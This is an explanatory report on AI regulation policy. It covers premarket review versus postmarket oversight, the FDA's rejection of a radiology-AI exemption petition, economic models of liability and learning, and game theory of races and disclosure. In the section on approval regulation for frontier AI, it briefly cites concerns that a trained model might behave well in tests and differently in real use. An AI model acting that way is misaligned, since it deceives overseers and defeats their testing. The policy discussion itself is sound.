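# Trading Faster Market Access for Deeper Oversight in AI Regulation

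## What is traded: review before sale and oversight after it

Premarket review is a regulator's examination of a product before its maker may sell or release it. Postmarket oversight covers the duties and checks that apply once the product is in use, such as monitoring, incident reports, follow-up studies, inspections and recalls. Some regulators let a company release a product sooner if it accepts closer scrutiny afterwards. Here, "fast track" means any route that shortens or waives premarket review in return for added postmarket duties, not just the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drug programme named Fast Track, which is separate. Drug regulators have made such exchanges since the early 1990s, and interest has since spread to financial services and, more recently, to artificial intelligence.

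In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which makes software that helps doctors read X-rays and CT scans, asked the FDA for a trade of this kind. Companies normally need FDA clearance for each new product of this type. Under the proposal, as described in the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI* (2025), a manufacturer with at least one cleared product could release others without a new review if it monitored them in use, met new transparency rules and provided mandatory training for users. Companies could still choose the ordinary review. The FDA refused on April 1, 2026. Among other objections, it said the petition gave it no way to evaluate each company's monitoring plan, as Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

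### What each kind of scrutiny can find

Before sale, the company must show at a series of points that its product is safe and effective. *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study by the Ada Lovelace Institute of whether the FDA's methods would suit general-purpose AI, calls these points "approval gates". If the evidence falls short, the product stays off the market and the public is not exposed to any faults it has.

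Testing before sale also has a technical advantage because the testers can know the right answers. A company can run its software on scans whose diagnoses doctors have already confirmed and count the mistakes. Carey reports that the FDA, in its reply to Harrison.ai, pointed out that in an ordinary clinic the truth about a patient may not come out until a wrong output has led to a misdiagnosis.

But a test before sale is small. Drug studies before approval involve "several hundred to several thousand patients", according to the FDA's *Postmarketing Surveillance Programs*, and so cannot reveal every side effect. Suppose a drug causes a serious reaction in one user in 10,000, and the company tests it on 3,000 people. The chance that the trial contains no cases is (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 74%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the company would need roughly 30,000 participants,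 and one case would prove little about the cause. If a million people take the drug after approval, about 100 will have the reaction.

Unlike that of most drugs, the performance of an AI product can change after release even if nobody touches the software, a problem usually called drift. If a hospital buys new scanners or its patients get older, a program that did well on the old images may do worse on the new ones. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on monitoring medical AI, the FDA noted that companies often evaluate these devices on past data or fixed benchmarks. It wrote that such methods give a baseline but are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments".

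Misuse is also hard to predict because it depends on what users decide to do. The effects of very wide use are hard to predict too. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that the FDA mostly assesses a medical device in a narrow setting, while a general-purpose model can do many tasks and other companies build their own products on it. A single fault in the model can appear in all of those products at once.

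Postmarket oversight has limits too. According to the FDA's *Postmarket Requirements (Devices)*, device makers must report malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths, keep tracking systems, register their facilities and, in some cases, carry out further studies. Doctors and patients can also send in reports voluntarily. A problem is reported only if somebody notices it and connects it with the product. Reports can point to a possible danger, but they don't give a reliable rate of harm because they don't show how many people used the product without trouble. NTIA's *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, praised the FDA's incident database as a model for AI but warned of over-reporting if the rules for what counts are vague.

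The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted an approval gate for the most capable models and heavier monitoring after release, and NTIA said that policymakers should consider both, at least for high-risk systems. Neither treated one kind of scrutiny as a replacement for the other. A fast track makes the stronger assumption that more monitoring after release can make up for less review before it. That may be true for slow drift, which a premarket test would have missed anyway, but it is much less plausible for a fault that a good test would have caught quickly.

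### How medical devices reach the US market

How much a company gains by skipping premarket review depends on which review its device would otherwise need. US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, as the FDA summarised in the Federal Register (2025) when it published Harrison.ai's request. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration, and most are exempt from premarket review. Class II devices also need special controls, such as performance standards or patient registries. The maker of a Class II device usually files a 510(k), named after a section of the law, and may not sell the device until the FDA finds it "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. If there is no such predecessor, the maker can use the route described in the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* and show that general controls, alone or with special controls, give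 reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Once the FDA grants the request, other companies can cite the new device as the predecessor in their own 510(k)s. Class III covers devices that support life, are very important in preventing impairment of health, or present a potentially unreasonable risk of illness or injury. These generally need premarket approval, the most stringent route. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* explains that the company must supply valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective.

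In *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and Youn (2026) counted 1,430 US authorisations for medical AI through the end of 2025, of which 1,376 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances. Trading away review before sale would therefore usually mean giving up a comparison with an existing product, though that comparison can require a good deal of performance testing.

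In the second quarter of 2026, the median traditional 510(k) for an AI device took 170.5 days from receipt to decision, according to *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), a count by the consultancy Innolitics. The quarter's two De Novo requests took 328 and 485 days. The FDA's goal for De Novo is 150 days, excluding the time a company spends answering a formal request for more information. The Cato Institute's *AI and Health Care*, which argues for lighter regulation, puts the cost of testing and compliance at a few hundred thousand dollars for the simplest software 510(k)s and tens of millions for a complex Class III device that needs clinical trials. Any savings from reducing review before sale would multiply for a company with a dozen products in development.

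### The five terms of a trade

Any such bargain must specify who is eligible, what the regulator waives, what the company must do afterwards and by when, and what happens if the company doesn't do it.

Eligibility for faster market access can depend on the patient's need or on the company's record. The US accelerated approval route is based on need. It lets companies sell drugs for serious conditions on early evidence because very ill people may not be able to wait for the last trial. Harrison.ai proposed relying on the company's record, so that one earlier clearance for related software would make a company eligible. The American College of Radiology (2026), relaying doubts from radiologists who had written to it, told the FDA that one clearance does not necessarily show that a company's quality controls will work for software aimed at a different part of the body.

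Regulators also give up different things. Under accelerated approval, the regulator accepts weaker proof, so a company can rely on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, in place of an outcome patients care about, such as longer life. Harrison.ai wanted the filing requirement itself removed. The FDA's TEMPO pilot for digital health devices relies on enforcement discretion, meaning that the agency chooses not to enforce a requirement that remains law. Mondaq's *FDA Drives Digital Health Forward With Pilot Program For Chronic Condition Devices* lists premarket authorisation and rules protecting people in research among the requirements that TEMPO may leave unenforced. Companies gain less security from this than they would from a change in the law. *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, warned companies that the discretion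 may be temporary and that the FDA will probably want their devices to obtain authorisation eventually.

In return for faster access, a company may have to supply data on its product or prove that the product works. The FDA says firms in TEMPO must collect, monitor and report data on how their devices perform. A drug company with accelerated approval must run a confirmatory trial, which is meant to show that the drug benefits patients, and the result can be negative. Monitoring data are seldom as conclusive, since there is often no comparison group. Someone also has to do the monitoring, and the American College of Radiology reported a worry among its members that Harrison.ai's plan would shift the work of checking software to hospitals and clinics, which get no dedicated payment for it.

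Deadlines and penalties matter after release because a company no longer loses sales by delaying. If a De Novo applicant does not fully answer the FDA's formal questions within 180 days, the agency treats the request as withdrawn and the device stays off the market. After release, a company that is late with its data keeps selling until the regulator acts, and by then doctors and patients may rely on the product. The FDA has accepted some of this risk even for its highest class of devices. Its 2015 guidance, *Balancing Premarket and Postmarket Data Collection for Devices Subject to Premarket Approval*, concerns how much evidence can wait until after approval. As the National Law Review noted, the company may later have to withdraw the device or accept limits on its sale and uses.

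TEMPO, which the FDA announced in December 2025, is useful to compare with the older schemes because it has become a real programme. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* links it to ACCESS, a Medicare programme that pays for the care of chronic conditions. A manufacturer may request enforcement discretion for a device, which can include AI software, intended for that care. When choosing participants, the FDA considers whether a device could put patients at serious risk, and patients must give "enhanced consent" after learning that the device is in a pilot, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door*.

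The middle column below covers the regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which selected firms test products with real users under adapted or waived rules. Sandboxes vary widely by country, so the entries describe the common pattern.

| | Accelerated approval (drugs) | Regulatory sandbox | TEMPO (digital health devices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Drugs for serious conditions | Firms that the regulator selects, usually with a new product or service | Makers that the FDA selects, for devices used in ACCESS care |
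| What the regulator waives | Proof of benefit to patients before sale; a surrogate endpoint is enough | Some rules, in whole or in part, during the test | Enforcement of premarket authorisation and of some research rules |
| What the company owes | A confirmatory trial | A supervised test, with safeguards for customers and reports to the regulator | Data on performance in use |
| By when | The completion date agreed for the trial | The end of a fixed test period | Data during the pilot; probably authorisation later |
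| On failure | The FDA can withdraw its approval | The regulator can end the test | The FDA can start enforcing the rules again |

### Deregulation, quicker reviews and other rewards

A regulator that drops a requirement unconditionally gets no extra oversight in return. The Cato Institute describes several recent FDA steps like this, including broader guidance under which a wellness device that measures blood pressure with an optical sensor can avoid enforcement of medical device rules. For chatbots, Cato proposes a trade in which the FDA would hold off enforcing its device rules against companies that adapt general-purpose models for health questions if those companies disclose how the models perform and report cases where users are harmed.

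Trading faster access for deeper oversight can be hard to distinguish from deregulation. Makers of Class II devices already have to handle complaints, report injuries and manage recalls, so a promise to keep doing so adds no oversight. Only duties that go beyond the existing ones count as the company's side of the bargain, and only if the regulator can check them, because a fast track whose added duties nobody enforces is still deregulation.

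Speeding up a review without changing its requirements is a separate matter. Under priority review, the FDA aims to decide on a drug in about six months instead of ten, but the company still has to meet the same standard of evidence. The predetermined change control plan, which the FDA suggested to Harrison.ai as an alternative, is harder to classify. Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* explains that a manufacturer with such a plan specifies future software updates in advance and can make them without a new filing each time. The FDA still examines those changes before users get them, but it does so earlier, as part of the original review.

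Governments can also reward companies for accepting scrutiny with something other than speed. A law might protect an AI developer from certain lawsuits if it submits to outside audits, which could change its behaviour a great deal without making a release any earlier. Schemes sometimes combine rewards. TEMPO offers relief from premarket requirements in a setting where Medicare also pays for the care, so a company might join for the money, the time saved or both.

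### Two questions for the evidence

Every one of these routes is formally voluntary, but may not be in practice. If an ordinary review takes half a year and a rival can use that time to sign up hospitals, a company may feel that it has to take the fast track too, along with whatever duties come with it. The fast track would then be a de facto mandate, because firms could not in practice decline it even though no law required it. An article on Mondaq suggested that TEMPO "may reshape the current state of competition" in digital health. Morgan Lewis gave some reason for doubt, since companies whose products are already authorised would gain little from the pilot and taking part can use up a lot of staff time. The first question to settle with evidence is therefore whether firms can in practice decline the fast track.

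An evaluation of this trade also has to consider whether safety improves. Earlier release helps people who need a product that works and harms those who get one that a fuller review would have stopped. Added monitoring can reduce the number harmed, provided the company does the monitoring it promised and the regulator acts on the findings. Judging the effect on safety requires a comparison with the same products under ordinary review, which few studies have been able to make directly.

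## Economic models of when scrutiny can wait

Since at least the early 1980s, economists have compared safety rules that apply before an activity starts with penalties that apply after it does harm. In their models, a regulator can relax the initial rules if the later penalties are strong enough. A fast track relies on the same reasoning, and the models help show when it holds.

### Shavell on safety standards and liability

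In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared two ways of controlling accidents. A regulator can set a safety standard that a company must meet before it starts, or the law can let the company go ahead and make it pay for any harm it does (liability). Shavell identified four things that determine which works better: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm, whether its victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

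A companion work, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts most of this into mathematics. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as spending rises, and h the harm an accident would do. Society does best when the company minimises

x + p(x) × h

Companies should spend on care until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. Those that could do more harm should spend more.

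Liability alone usually produces too little care. If victims sue with probability q and the company has assets of y, the company minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

because it cannot pay out more than it owns. Take a company that could do $100,000 of harm, with assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance of facing a lawsuit. It takes only as much care as it would if the harm were $30,000.

A safety standard binds a company regardless of its assets. But Shavell assumed that the regulator cannot tell which companies are more dangerous, so it must set a single standard suited to the average company. As a result, safer companies spend too much on safety and more dangerous ones spend too little.

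Shavell found that combining regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone. Liability also lets the regulator set a lower standard, because the more dangerous companies will choose to exceed it. In his numerical example, an accident could do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the company. With regulation alone, the best standard required companies to spend $86.12 on care. If companies also faced liability, had assets of $80,000 and had a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard fell to $70 and affected only companies that would do less than about $13,000 of harm. With assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance of being sued, the best standard was again $86.12 and liability added nothing.

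So a regulator can ask for less at the start only if the later consequences are strong enough to change companies' behaviour. Shavell also considered a danger the regulator understands better than companies do. When he doubled the harm from this danger from $10,000 to $20,000 without the companies knowing, the best standard when regulation and liability are used together rose from $70 to $81. The standard rose because companies take too little care against a risk they underestimate, even if they would have to pay for the harm in full.

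Liability differs from postmarket oversight, though. Courts act only after someone is harmed, which Shavell counted as a saving in administrative costs, whereas a monitoring programme costs money even if nothing goes wrong. His model also leaves out learning about a product by watching it in use, which a fast track mainly relies on.

### Learning before and after release

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, built a model in which evidence keeps arriving after a product goes on sale. The product is either good or bad for society, and at the start nobody knows which. The firm and the regulator share an estimate of the probability that it is good, and they revise it as evidence comes in. The evidence is noisy, but it tends to drift upwards if the product is good and downwards if it is bad. Events then run in this order:

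1. The regulator commits itself to an approval standard and a withdrawal standard. Each is a probability that the product is good.
2. The firm tests the product and pays for every week of testing. Everyone can see the results. The firm may give up at any point.
3. If the probability reaches the approval standard, the product goes on sale and the firm starts to earn a steady income from it.
4. Evidence from use comes in, perhaps faster than in testing and perhaps slower. If the probability falls to the withdrawal standard, the regulator takes the product off the market for good.

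Learning about the product after release requires no direct spending, but a bad product harms its users and the rest of society. The firm earns the same income whether the product is good or bad, an assumption that suits cases where customers cannot follow the technical evidence. Without regulation, the firm would therefore release the product immediately and never withdraw it.

Henry and colleagues first worked out what an ideal regulator would do if it also controlled the testing. It would require a higher probability that a product is good to approve it than to keep it on the market. Suppose a good product is worth +10 a month to society and a bad one −30, so that the average value is zero when the probability of a good product is 75%. The regulator would withdraw a product only once that probability fell somewhat below 75%, since withdrawal is final and the next evidence might be favourable.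 It would not approve a product at the withdrawal threshold, because the first bad news would then force a withdrawal.

More testing makes an approved product more likely to be good, but it also costs money and delays a possibly good product from reaching the people who need it. Once the expense and harm from delay match the gain from more testing, it is better to approve the product and monitor it in use than to keep testing. That point comes sooner when good products bring larger benefits or bad ones do less damage. Henry and colleagues applied this reasoning to COVID-19 vaccines and argued that, because the benefits were so large, approval should come earlier and learning should move quickly to actual use.

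They also asked how a regulator should allow for the firm's interests. The firm pays for the testing but may receive only part of the benefit of a good product. A vaccine, for instance, also protects people who never buy it. If its share is small enough, the firm will abandon promising products too early. To prevent this, the regulator should remove liability and lower both standards, so that products enter the market on weaker evidence and stay there despite worse later evidence. If the firm captures nearly all of the benefit, it will keep testing doubtful products for too long, because it doesn't bear the harm they might do. The best policy is then to leave both standards at the ideal level and use liability to discourage this.

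Supporters of fast tracks could cite the case for leniency, but under it the regulator becomes more tolerant after release as well as before. The purpose is to keep firms developing useful products. That is a strong reason for leniency toward a vaccine, but a much weaker one for a product whose maker already collects most of its value.

Another result is more encouraging for strict oversight after release. A firm that chooses its own launch date has a reason to test first if it knows the regulator will remove the product when the evidence gets bad enough. A product with better evidence at launch is further from removal and will probably earn for longer. A believable threat of withdrawal can therefore replace some of the pressure from premarket review.

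### A worked example

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on how quickly the regulator removes bad products. Suppose 80% of the products in a category are good and 20% are bad, with the same values of +10 and −30 a month. A full review takes 12 months and stops every bad product. The fast track admits every product immediately, and the regulator removes the bad ones after T months.

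The fast track gives people 12 extra months of each good product, for an average gain of 0.8 × 10 × 12 = 96 per product. It also exposes them to each bad product for T months, for an average loss of 0.2 × 30 × T = 6T per product. The gain exceeds the loss if T is less than 16 months.

Removal can take longer than the review would have because the average product here is worth +2 a month (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30), even when nobody knows which ones are bad. If only 75% are good, the average value is zero and the limit on T is 12 months, the length of the review. Below 75%, the regulator has to remove bad products in less time than a full review would have taken.

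The fast track may lower the share of good products. A company often knows more about its product than the regulator does, and a company that doubts its product would pass a full review gains most from avoiding one. If the option attracts enough weak products to bring the good share down to 60%, the gain falls to 72, the cost rises to 12T and the limit drops to 6 months. A removal time of 10 months, which was short enough at 80%, would then do more harm than good, even though the regulator's monitoring was no worse than before. A regulator that judged applicants' likely quality from past applications for full review could easily miss this decline. Quick removal offers some protection, because a company that expects only a few months of sales may decide that a launch isn't worth the cost.

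Removing a product also cannot undo some harms, such as a leak of private data, a death or a permanent injury. Suppose each bad release causes a one-time irreversible harm of size L. With the good share back at 80% and removal after 6 months, the fast track is ahead by 96 − 36 = 60 before counting L. The irreversible harm averages 0.2 × L per release, so the fast track falls behind once L exceeds 300. Faster removal raises this threshold, but only to 480, even if the regulator could remove bad products immediately.

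The table gives the longest removal time at which the fast track still breaks even.

| Share of good products | No irreversible harm | L = 100 | L = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36 months | 32.7 months | 26 months |
| 80% | 16 months | 12.7 months | 6 months |
| 75% | 12 months | 8.7 months | 2 months |
| 60% | 6 months | 2.7 months | Never breaks even |

T has to be an average over all bad products, including those that stay on the market for years. If the regulator removes 90% of them after 6 months and the rest after ten years, the average is 17.4 months. The fast track is then the worse choice in the 80% case, even though the regulator removes most bad products well within the limit.

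The example also assumes that the full review catches every bad product, which overstates the protection lost by skipping it. Real reviews miss rare side effects and problems that develop only in use. If the review missed half of the bad products, and the regulator took the same T months to remove those after an ordinary launch, the fast track would add only half as much exposure to bad products. Its extra cost would be 3T, and the limit would double to 32 months.

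### What has to be true for the trade to work

Harm continues until people stop using the product, so fast detection is not enough. If the regulator finds a fault after 6 months and the company then contests the withdrawal for another 11, T is 17 months and the fast track in the basic example is no longer the better option. For AI systems, detection can also be slow if users cannot recognise a wrong output.

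Henry and colleagues assumed that the regulator can bind itself in advance to a withdrawal standard. Real agencies may find that hard once people rely on the product. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft but rarely does. Henry and colleagues cited its grounding of the DC-10 in 1979, after a crash in Chicago killed more than 270 people. They also judged that weaknesses in drug surveillance keep the FDA from ordering withdrawals promptly.

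Agencies may also be too slow to approve products. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator that outsiders will later judge using information it didn't have when it decided. Such a regulator limits or delays approvals even when it isn't waiting for new evidence. If fear of blame is why a review takes 12 months, shortening the review might reduce protection only slightly. But the same fear might also make a regulator hesitate to withdraw a product, since doing so draws attention to its earlier approval.

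The more permanent the harm, the stronger the case for finding it before release. In an early draft of their paper, Henry and colleagues noted that withdrawal is very costly for oil drilling in sensitive areas, the introduction of genetically modified organisms and company mergers, and they called advance review the natural instrument in these cases. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) studied activities that are costly to undo and whose effects become known only once they are under way. They worked out when a regulator should commit to not reopening its decision. If such a commitment is best, a promise of closer scrutiny later is worth little, and the regulator has to rely mainly on the initial check.

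Henry and colleagues also examined a version of their model in which the evidence after release consists of a single disaster. While nothing happens, everyone grows more confident that the product is good. The disaster then proves it bad, and the regulator withdraws it only after the harm has occurred. A long clean record can therefore reassure people without protecting them. A product that slowly gets less accurate gives a regulator more warning than one that works normally until it fails badly.

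The trade also depends on who has a reason to look for problems, since a company that is already selling may have something to lose and nothing to gain from more evidence. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that divides limited resources between developing a product and investigating its possible harms, so more investigation makes the product less likely to succeed. The regulator can act only after release. If it knows the harm, it can ban the product, or allow it and impose a fine. If it doesn't, it can investigate or try to ban the product as a precaution.

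Figueroa and colleagues found that when the rules lead the regulator to make efficient decisions after release, the company has no reason to investigate harm beforehand. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows the product unless somebody has proved it harmful, so investigating could only expose the company to a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless somebody has measured the harm, but if the company measures it to avoid the ban, the fine takes all of its profit. To get the company to investigate, the law would have to depart from what is efficient after release, for example by letting the regulator ban a product without proof even when the expected harm is modest, or by limiting fines when it is large.

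This favours making fast-track permission temporary. If a company has to stop selling after a fixed time unless it supplies good evidence, it loses money when that evidence is missing. Figueroa and colleagues had in mind products that a company cannot easily change, such as asbestos or lead paint, so the result may be too pessimistic for software. A company that can fix faults with an update has more reason to look for them.

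*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes another incentive, from the drug industry. New drugs tend to be more profitable than old ones, so a drug company will soon need the FDA's approval again and wants to keep a good reputation with the agency. This should encourage it to meet its obligations after a drug goes on sale. The incentive doesn't always work, since the paper also reports that companies leave many of the trials they owe after approval unstarted, unfinished or only partly reported. It would be weaker still for a firm that has only one product or never has to return to the regulator.

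### Numbers the models cannot supply

A model can show that removal within 16 months is fast enough if 80% of products are good, but the share of good products and the time removal takes in practice have to come from evidence outside the model. An economist could make the fast track in the worked example look excellent or reckless by choosing different values, even with correct arithmetic.

Researchers can estimate some of the values by following products after release and recording how many turn out to be harmful, how long those stay on the market and how much damage they do. The quality of the products that would use a new fast track is harder to estimate because it depends on which companies apply, and nobody can observe that until the track exists. Some harms also leave no record, so a regulator that counted only the harmful products it had found would underestimate how many there are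 and the average time to removal.

The models also leave out products that are good for some users and bad for others, or that change after approval. A regulator could restrict such a product to the users it helps or require a repair. Either option would make a fast track safer than it appears in models where the regulator can only allow full sale or withdraw the product completely.

### Does approval regulation suit AI?

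Carpenter has written a history of drug regulation at the FDA, and he and Ezell asked whether that system would work for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They used "approval regulation" to mean required tests combined with approval gates like those the Ada Lovelace Institute described. The tests and the power to refuse approval support each other. Companies run more tests than they otherwise would because they cannot sell without them, and the regulator can insist on good methods because it needs the results.

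On this view, a fast track loses the chance to stop a bad product before release, and may also lose some of the evidence about it, because companies no longer have to produce that evidence in order to sell. Duties added after release would need to replace both the review and the pressure to produce evidence.

Carpenter and Ezell argued that approval works for drugs because of conditions that took decades to develop. The regulator knows what the product is, because a drug is a particular molecule, and it generally knows which company is responsible. Researchers have long experience measuring common dangers such as liver damage. Clinical trials are hard to hide, and so are large-scale sales of an unapproved drug, because insurers and doctors track what they pay for and prescribe.

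They found most of these conditions weak or missing for frontier AI in 2024. After a regulator has examined a model, other companies can retrain it or connect it to new tools, which may change its risks. The company that offers the model to the public may not have built it, and may lack the information needed to test it properly. A model can also be dangerous before release, for example if somebody steals it, so a check at the point of sale could come too late.

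The tests were also a problem, because testers look mainly for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compared this with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also cited concerns that training might teach an advanced model to behave well in tests and differently in real use. AI developers were supervised far less than banks in the United States, where government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners as of May 2022.

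Carpenter and Ezell doubted that approval regulation would suit AI, but they left open the possibility and gave several reasons it might work. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it might be able to detect projects that developers fail to report. High costs could also leave only a few developers for a regulator to watch. Drug regulation also began with weaker powers. The US law of 1906 let the government inspect drugs on the market and remove them, but not block new ones. Review before sale came in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. This history suggests that regulators could use lighter rules for AI to learn how to run a stricter system later.

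Their doubts about premarket review are also a weak argument for relying on oversight after release. If a regulator cannot say which version of a model it has approved, it will have trouble working out which version caused an incident. Carpenter and Ezell made the related point that combining reports of harm makes sense only if the systems behind them are similar enough to compare. If companies can hide or misreport their tests, they may be able to do the same with monitoring data. A fast track removes the need for a convincing test before release, but it still needs an identifiable product, a responsible company and a regulator able to observe what happens after release.

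Carpenter and Ezell acknowledged that the most severe harms could leave society in a position that is hard to escape, so gradual learning might come too late to be useful. Suppose that 99% of releases in the worked example were good. However quickly the regulator acted, the fast track would still be the worse choice once the irreversible harm from a bad release exceeded 11,880, about 99 years' worth of benefit from one good product. Carpenter and Ezell also warned that being able to imagine a catastrophe does not justify the strictest possible response. A regulator would need to know how likely the catastrophe was, and they doubted that anyone could yet assign such probabilities to the risks of frontier AI.

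## Game theory of how an option becomes compulsory

A fast track can become compulsory in practice because a rival would otherwise reach customers first, because buyers would treat refusal as a sign of a bad product, or because a government or large buyer penalizes refusal. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to distinguish these causes. It also explains why heavy use of a fast track doesn't prove that companies had no choice.

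### A race for early sales

Suppose two companies of the same size are about to launch competing products. If both go through ordinary review, each earns 10. A company that takes the fast track alone gets a head start, which takes 6 in sales from its rival, and pays 2 for monitoring. It earns 10 + 6 − 2 = 14 and its rival earns 4. If both take the fast track, neither gets a head start and each earns 10 − 2 = 8. The table shows the company's earnings first and its rival's second.

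| | Rival takes standard route | Rival takes fast track |
|---|---|---|
| Company takes standard route | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| Company takes fast track | 14, 4 | 8, 8 |

If a company expects its rival to wait, it earns 14 by going fast and 10 by waiting. If it expects its rival to go fast, it earns 8 by going fast and 4 by waiting. The fast track earns 4 more either way, so it is the dominant strategy. Both companies therefore take it and earn 8 each, less than the 10 each would have earned if the option had never existed.

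The gain from going fast is always the value of the head start minus the cost of monitoring, so the result reverses once monitoring costs more than 6. At a cost of 7, a company earns 9 instead of 10 by going fast alone, and 3 instead of 4 by following its rival. Both companies then stay on the standard route. The value of the head start therefore limits how much oversight a regulator can ask for in return for faster access.

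That value also depends on how slow the ordinary review is. Suppose monitoring costs 7 and nobody uses the fast track. If the ordinary review gets slower and the value of the head start rises from 6 to 8, the fast track becomes dominant even though its terms haven't changed, and each company ends up with 3.

Economists have built similar models of AI development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) surveys them. It cites Armstrong and colleagues (2016) for showing how the value of arriving first can weaken incentives for safety, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) for work in which a more fragmented industry shifts resources toward speed.

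Companies may hold back if going fast puts their own business at risk. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how quickly to improve their technology while safety advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the stable outcome. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader eventually pauses to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can sustain itself, so the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects the other to do.

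A fast track could carry a milder shared risk, because a scandal over one product can put buyers off the whole category. Suppose each company on the fast track exposes both companies to an expected loss of 3. A company still earns 1 more by going fast, but if both go fast, each earns only 8 − 6 = 2. Neither would hold back unless the loss that each fast-track company imposes on both exceeded 4.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Confidential applications to a fast track could have the same effect. If a company would learn of its rival's application only on launch day, it has more reason to apply first.

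Some experimental evidence suggests that people copy a rival's risky choices. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The researchers predicted that people would take fewer risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% rather than 60%, and that personal attitudes to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. In a further analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so. The evidence that falling behind had a similar effect was weaker and depended on how the researchers set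 up the analysis. They looked for both patterns after their main predictions had failed, so the findings need to be tested again.

Evidence from working scientists is stronger. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists competing to publish protein structures. The structures with the most scientific potential attracted the most competition, and scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about being first, which suggests that the race was at least partly responsible. Hill and Stein put the cost of improving the low-quality structures at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The two-company game leaves out this damage because it assumes that a company's product is equally good on either route. A company in a hurry may also cut its own testing short.

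The game also counts only what the companies earn, and the public may do better or worse than they do. In the earlier example, where 80% of products were good, users gained 60 per product if the regulator removed bad ones after 6 months. They could gain that much even while both companies lost money on monitoring. If removal took 20 months, users would lose 24 per product and the fast track would be bad for everyone. The two companies could return to earning 10 each by agreeing to avoid the fast track, but that might make patients wait an extra year for a useful product.

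### Inference from refusal

A fast track can become compulsory without a race if buyers draw conclusions from a company's refusal to accept monitoring. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) illustrates the reasoning with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may be vague or silent but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven could have charged more by promising seven. If the seller promises nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

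The same reasoning can lead companies to accept monitoring one after another. Suppose five companies sell products worth 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 to buyers, and monitoring is free and reveals each product's true value.

1. At first no company accepts monitoring. Buyers cannot tell the products apart, so they pay the average, 70.
2. The company with the best product accepts monitoring and gets 90.
3. The average of the other four is 65, so buyers now pay only that much for an unmonitored product. The company worth 80 accepts monitoring too.
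4. The average drops to 60 and the company worth 70 joins. It then drops to 55 and the company worth 60 joins.
5. Only the weakest company remains, and buyers know that its product is worth 50. It has nothing left to hide.

Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot misreport it. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The salesman then has no better option than to disclose everything that matters.

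Unravelling depends on strong assumptions. Dranove and Jin's research review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), lists eight and points out that voluntary disclosure is incomplete in many real markets. One assumption is that disclosure costs nothing. If monitoring costs 6 in the example, the company worth 60 would end up with 54 by joining and 55 by staying out. It therefore stays out, and the process stops with three companies monitored and two not.

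The information also has to be verifiable. If a company compiled its own monitoring results and nobody audited them, buyers would have little reason to distinguish it from a company that refused. Even accurate results can be selective. In Milgrom's model, when the buyer can absorb only a few pieces of data, the salesman can do best by reporting the most favourable ones.

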